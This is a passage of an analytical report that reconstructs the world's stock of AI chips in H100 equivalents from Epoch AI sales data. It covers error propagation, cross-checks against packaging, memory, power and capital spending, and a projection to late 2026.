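The best starting point is Epoch AI's table of chip sales from 28 January 2026, which gives a number, a capacity and usually a 90% interval for each chip in each quarter. Its rows add up to 18.1 million H100e. However, the table stops on 26 October for Nvidia, on 2 November for Google's TPUs and at the end of September for AMD. It also predates the correction to Trainium2 and leaves out Cambricon. Five changes bring it up to the end of the year:

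- **Nvidia** earned about $51.4 billion of compute revenue in its quarter to January 2026, and about 73% of that quarter fell in 2025. If 97% was hardware and the average chip cost $43,000, that is about 840,000 more Blackwells. With October's sales, Nvidia's fourth quarter comes to 2.85 million H100e, within 4% of the 2.96 million in the Voronoi chart cited earlier. The total below uses the chart's figure.
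- **Google's** TPUs arrived at a rate of about 9,300 H100e a day in October. Epoch AI's estimate for the first quarter of 2026, 441,000 chips, works out at about 9,400 a day. At that pace, the missing 59 days add about 550,000 H100e.
- **AMD** earned about $7.2 billion from Instinct chips in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the table accounts for $4.7 billion of that. The other $2.5 billion would buy about 240,000 H100e at the third quarter's prices.
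- **Amazon's** corrected Trainium2 count removes about 770,000 H100e.
- **Cambricon's** chips add about 35,000.

| Chip family | Chips (millions) | H100e (millions) | Factor each way | 90% interval (millions of H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 1.3 | 0.25–0.42 |
| Nvidia H100, H200 and H800 | 4.4 | 4.42 | 1.2 | 3.7–5.3 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 1.25 | 0.18–0.28 |
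| Nvidia Blackwell | 3.4 | 8.65 | 1.2 | 7.2–10.4 |
| Google TPU | 6.1 | 3.65 | 1.4 | 2.6–5.1 |
| AMD Instinct | 0.9 | 1.26 | 1.4 | 0.9–1.8 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.4 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 0.84–1.01 |
| Amazon Trainium1 and Inferentia | 1.0 | 0.19 | 2 | 0.10–0.38 |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.25 | 0.71 | 1.5 | 0.47–1.07 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 1.35 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Subtotal | 21.1 | 20.4 | | |
| Other designers and consumer GPUs | not known | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.3–2.0 |
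| Total | | 21.2 | | see below |

A factor of 1.2 means the interval runs from the central value divided by 1.2 to the central value multiplied by 1.2. For Nvidia, the factors come from adding up Epoch AI's quarterly limits. The others involve more judgement. Epoch AI's limits for TPUs imply a factor of about 1.3, but one change of assumptions in January 2026 moved its TPU estimate by 36%, so 1.4 is safer. Its range for Huawei is about 1.2 each way, which is too narrow given how much the analysts disagree. The 0.8 million in the allowance is a guess, with an upper limit of about a tenth of the world's stock.

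Diverted chips need no row of their own, wherever their number falls in the interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

### From 15 million to 20 million

Epoch AI's first published total was much lower. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates it to 8 January 2026. Working backwards from the later table suggests it covered sales up to about September 2025.

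| Step | Change (millions of H100e) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to September 2025, on the original assumptions | | 15.8 |
| New assumptions about TPU models and margins | +0.7 | 16.5 |
| The part of the fourth quarter in the January table | +1.5 | 18.1 |
| Trainium2 correction | −0.8 | 17.3 |
| Rest of the fourth quarter for Nvidia, Google and AMD | +3.0 | 20.3 |
| Cambricon | +0.04 | 20.4 |

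The two big revisions, one up and one down, almost cancelled out, so nearly all of the increase comes from three more months of sales. They cancelled by luck, since they concerned different companies and had different causes. An estimate can look stable from one edition to the next even when its parts change a lot.

The reconstruction also fits Epoch AI's later figures. With the Trainium2 correction, it gives 16.0 million H100e at the end of September 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of about 16 million.

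### How the errors combine

Each part of the total is roughly lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits quantities like prices and chip counts, where an estimate is about as likely to be 20% too high as to be too low by the same factor. If the 90% interval is a factor f each way, the spread of the logarithm is:

σ = ln f ÷ 1.645

The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations on each side of the middle of a bell curve that takes in 90% of cases. For Blackwell, f is 1.2, so σ is 0.182 ÷ 1.645, or 0.111. Multiplying by 8.65 million gives a standard deviation of about 0.96 million H100e. (The exact figure is 0.97 million, because a lognormal curve has a long upper tail.)

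How these standard deviations add up depends on whether the errors are related. Suppose two parts each have a standard deviation of 1 million. If their errors are independent, one will often be too high when the other is too low, and the sum's standard deviation is √(1² + 1²), or 1.4 million. If a single mistake causes both errors, nothing cancels and the sum's standard deviation is 2 million. When every pair of parts has the same correlation ρ, which runs from 0 for independent errors to 1 for fully shared ones, the general formula is:

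variance of the total = (1 − ρ) × (sum of the squared standard deviations) + ρ × (sum of the standard deviations)²

For the parts in the table, the squares sum to 2.2 and the standard deviations sum to 3.5, both counted in millions of H100e.

| Correlation between the parts | 90% interval for the total (millions of H100e) | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 19.2–24.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 18.0–25.5 | 7.5 |
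| 1 (fully shared) | 16.6–27.8 | 11.2 |

Fully shared errors make the interval 2.3 times as wide as independent errors do. Neither extreme is realistic. Nobody has measured the correlation, but a modest positive value such as 0.3 seems reasonable and would put the total between 18 and 25.5 million.

### Errors that the parts share

Analysts are the most obvious shared source. SemiAnalysis's work informs the prices of Nvidia's servers, the count of Huawei's chips and the estimates for Amazon's older chips. If the firm tends to overstate prices or output, several rows will be wrong.

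Memory prices also affect more than one row. Epoch AI uses the cost of a gigabyte of HBM to estimate what a TPU costs to make and how much more a B300 costs than a B200. If HBM costs more than Epoch AI assumes, its estimates of both prices are too low and both chip counts are too high.

The conversion to H100e affects every chip except the H100. The ratings of other designers' chips could be off by about 7% either way, which matters if the total is read as real computing speed rather than capacity on paper.

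Some errors partly cancel, because any revenue wrongly assigned to Hopper is missing from Blackwell. Using the unit figures Nvidia disclosed in October 2025 for both chip generations would raise the total by about 0.9 million H100e, which is well within the interval.

To estimate the memory bandwidth of all chips shipped, Epoch AI draws thousands of random chip counts from lognormal distributions. It also has to guess how many Hoppers were H200s, so it gives more weight to the draws that fit six known facts, including cumulative production of about 2 million H200s. The same technique could give more weight to world totals that fit Nvidia's disclosure.

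That estimate also shows how an interval can be too narrow. Epoch AI's 90% interval for total bandwidth, 68–75 million terabytes a second, is within about 5% each way because the test varied only the versions of each chip.

### Which inputs matter most

In the table below, one input at a time varies from the low end of its range to the high end while the others stay fixed.

| Input | Range | Change in the total (millions of H100e) |
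|---|---|---|
| Blackwell prices | $33,000–42,000 for a B200, $38,000–49,000 for a B300 | 2.1 |
| Designers left out and consumer GPUs | 0.3–2.0 million H100e | 1.7 |
| Broadcom's margin on TPUs | 50–65% | 1.4 |
| Hopper prices | $22,000–35,000, depending on the year | 1.2 |
| AMD's revenue, prices and mix | A factor of 1.4 each way | 0.9 |
| Mix of TPU models | Before and after the January 2026 revision | 0.8 |
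| Huawei's output and ratings | A factor of 1.5 each way | 0.6 |
| Hardware's share of Nvidia's compute revenue | 95–99% | 0.6 |
| Number of Trainium2 chips | 10% either way | 0.2 |

An estimator with limited time should therefore work on Blackwell prices first. The omitted chips in the second row probably make up only about 4% of the total, but they rank so high because hardly anyone has studied them. Huawei gets far more attention, but even a large error in the estimate of its output would change the world total by only a few percent.

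### Bookkeeping mistakes

None of these intervals account for mistakes, and Epoch AI made one as large as some of the uncertainties above. Its list of chip owners has an "Other" category for chips left over after subtracting those of the named owners. Until April 2026, Epoch AI did not properly subtract Oracle's chips from this category, so they were counted under both Oracle and "Other". Epoch AI says this inflated the total by around 1 million H100e, or about 5%.

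Comparing the list of owners with the list of sales could have revealed the mistake, but better price data would not have. Both lists describe the same chips, so their totals should match, and after the correction they did. Anyone who calculates a residual should add the owners' chips back up and compare the result with the original total. This check matters even more for the residual itself. If the corrected "Other" category was close to the 3.36 million H100e mentioned earlier, the mistake had inflated it by about 30%.

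In January 2026, Epoch AI also found a bug in its Nvidia code, which had used higher Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the bug raised the Hopper count, but the price increase that Epoch AI made to fit Nvidia's disclosure lowered it again, almost to its earlier level.

### Checking against packaging and memory

Nearly every high-end AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS, TSMC's form of advanced packaging. Both were scarce in 2025, so their supply limits how many chips could exist.

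Epoch AI calculated how much of each the chips in its sales data would have needed:

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share that survive packaging)

It shifted each chip's demand about eight weeks earlier, because TSMC packages a chip well before anyone books its sale. It also added chips that designers had made but not sold. These included 600,000–700,000 H20s that Nvidia wrote off after the April 2025 export restrictions and about 700,000 H200s reportedly in stock at the end of the year.

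It then estimated supply separately. Industry reports put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. The memory maker Micron put the world market for HBM at about $35 billion in 2025.

On these figures, the chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 87% of the year's CoWoS capacity and 90% of the HBM. Making 11% more chips of the same types would have required the world's entire HBM supply. The top of the fully shared interval is hard to reconcile with this limit, because it would require the listed chip families to be 26% larger than estimated. A different mix of chips could relax the limit somewhat, since older models need less memory.

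Supply also makes a much lower count unlikely, though this evidence is weaker. If the count were 20% too high, the four designers would have used only about 75% of the HBM. SK Hynix and Micron had both sold out for the year, so other buyers would have had to take the remaining quarter. Logic wafers don't provide a useful test, because AI chips used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced capacity.

This check is only half independent. The supply figures owe nothing to Nvidia's revenue or prices, but the demand side starts from the same chip counts that it is supposed to test. Outside estimates of demand help a little:

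| Quantity | Epoch AI | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research) |
| Broadcom's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 (TPUs only) | 96,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Nvidia's share of HBM, 2025 | 69% | 68% (TrendForce) |
| Google's, AMD's and Amazon's combined share of HBM, 2025 | 21% | 27% (TrendForce) |

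Nvidia's figures agree closely. The last row and JP Morgan's figure for Broadcom are some evidence that Epoch AI may be undercounting chips from designers other than Nvidia, although Broadcom's wafers include some for Meta. JP Morgan's method isn't public, and its analysts read the same earnings statements as everyone else.

### Checking against electric power

The maximum rated power of all the chips in the total adds up to about 13 gigawatts. Epoch AI's first release gave more than 10 gigawatts for its smaller total. Epoch AI says a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, because of servers, networks and cooling. All the chips sold by the end of 2025 would therefore need around 26 gigawatts, and the 16 million H100e that were probably running would need around 20.

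The conversion from chips to power looks sound. Epoch AI estimated 920 H100e per megawatt for CoreWeave. At that rate, 20.4 million H100e would need about 22 gigawatts of IT power. The 26-gigawatt figure is about 16% higher, a plausible allowance for cooling and other building loads.

But this doesn't test the number of chips, because there seems to be no separate measurement of the electricity used by all the world's AI data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says only that AI compute draws "tens of gigawatts", which would also fit a total half or twice as large.

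Satellite images of individual sites are better evidence. They are largely independent of chip revenue, and by Epoch AI's estimate the sites in its database held 46% of deployed compute in December 2026. The true total must be at least the amount found at these sites, so the estimate of deployed compute can't be more than about twice the true figure. This is a very loose lower bound on the total, and it doesn't measure how much compute is elsewhere.

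### Checking against buyers' spending

Hyperscalers publish their capital spending in accounts separate from those that report Nvidia's revenue. These figures are a poor measure of the stock of compute, but they can be used to check whether its estimated growth is affordable.

The reconstructed total implies that designers sold 13.6 million H100e in 2025 and 5.2 million in 2024, a 2.6-fold increase. Epoch AI reports that hyperscalers' capital spending grew by about 70% in 2025, and that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying the two (1.7 × 1.3) gives about a 2.2-fold increase.

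Lower prices can explain why estimated compute grew faster than spending. In 2025 Nvidia's customers moved from Hopper to Blackwell, and its compute revenue per H100e fell from about $30,000 to about $17,600. A dollar therefore bought about 1.7 times as much computing capacity as the year before. With 70% more spending, capacity could have grown 2.9 times, so the estimate of 2.6 is consistent with what buyers spent.

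The test is only partly independent. The spending figures come from the buyers, but the price per H100e comes from the same model as the chip counts. Epoch AI also used Google's capital spending to estimate the company's TPU purchases, so part of the agreement results from the method.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the customs records behind the 10% estimate for China indicate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States, but national shares can't confirm a world total.

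### Scaling up from one vendor

A much quicker method is to estimate Nvidia's sales and divide by its share of the market:

world total = Nvidia's compute ÷ Nvidia's share of the world's compute

In Epoch AI's January summary, Nvidia had "over 60%" of the total. Dividing Nvidia's 13.6 million H100e by 60% gives 22.7 million, about 11% more than the full count. Nvidia's share in this reconstruction is 67%, but an estimator can only know that after counting everyone else's chips.

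The method also gives a badly wrong total if it uses the wrong kind of share. In 2025 Nvidia sold about 46% of the world's AI chips, which provided about 66% of the computing capacity and accounted for about 80% of the spending, because Nvidia's chips are more powerful than most and carry a higher margin. Nvidia sold 8.9 million H100e that year. Dividing that by its share of computing capacity gives the correct world total, 13.6 million. Dividing by its share of chips gives 19.4 million, and dividing by its share of spending, which is the share usually found in market reports, gives 11.2 million.

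Using one vendor's growth rate causes a similar error. In an older Epoch AI series, the computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019. Applying that rate to the 6.8 million H100e sold by the end of 2024 gives 15.5 million a year later, about a quarter too low. The rate averages over years of slower growth and leaves out the TPUs and Trainiums that other companies were adding.

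### Carrying the total forward to late 2026

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022, or a doubling every seven months, with a 90% interval of six to eight months. The rates differ mostly because the earlier analysis includes 2023, when sales surged after the release of ChatGPT. The newer rate is better for projections.

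This rate describes the chips added each quarter, not the total stock. To project the stock, an estimator has to increase the quarterly additions at this rate and then add them up. A 2.5-fold increase over a year is about 25.7% a quarter, compounded.

| Quarter | Added (millions of H100e) | Total sold by the end (millions of H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 4.4 | 20.4 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.6 | 25.9 |
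| Second quarter of 2026 | 7.0 | 32.9 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 8.8 | 41.7 |

By the end of September 2026, designers had probably sold about 42 million H100e, or 43 million with the same 4% allowance for omitted chips. If installation takes a quarter, about 33 million were running.

Doubling the stock itself over those nine months would give 40.8 million, almost the same answer. The shortcut works here because the latest quarter's additions were about 22% of the stock, close to the 20% they would reach if they kept growing 2.5-fold a year. It would have worked less well a year earlier, when the share was 28%. In 2025 additions grew 2.6-fold but the stock tripled, so applying the additions' growth rate to the stock would have underestimated the total by about 14%.

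Two other figures suggest that the projection is about right, or slightly high. Li's finding that capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, if it refers to the stock, turns the 12 million H100e sold by mid-2025 into about 31 million, compared with 33 million in the table. The third quarter can also be estimated from its parts:

- Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October would be about 4.9 million H100e if compute made up 80% of it and the chips were all B300s.
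- Epoch AI puts shipments of Google's TPUs at 2 million H100e.
- The remaining designers would add about 1.2 million if they had grown at the general rate.

These come to 8.1 million, about 8% less than the projection. Some of Nvidia's revenue came from Rubin, which may provide more compute per dollar than the B300, so the true figure could be higher.

Over only three quarters, the growth rate matters less than the starting point. The total would be 39 million if additions had grown 2-fold a year and 45 million if they had grown 3.3-fold. Carrying forward the 2025 interval with a correlation of 0.3 gives a wider range, about 35–50 million.

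A longer projection would depend much more on the growth rate, which may already be falling. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it wasn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Rubin. Money is a more serious limit, since Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Even if quarterly additions stayed at 8.8 million H100e, the total sold would rise by 84% over the following year.
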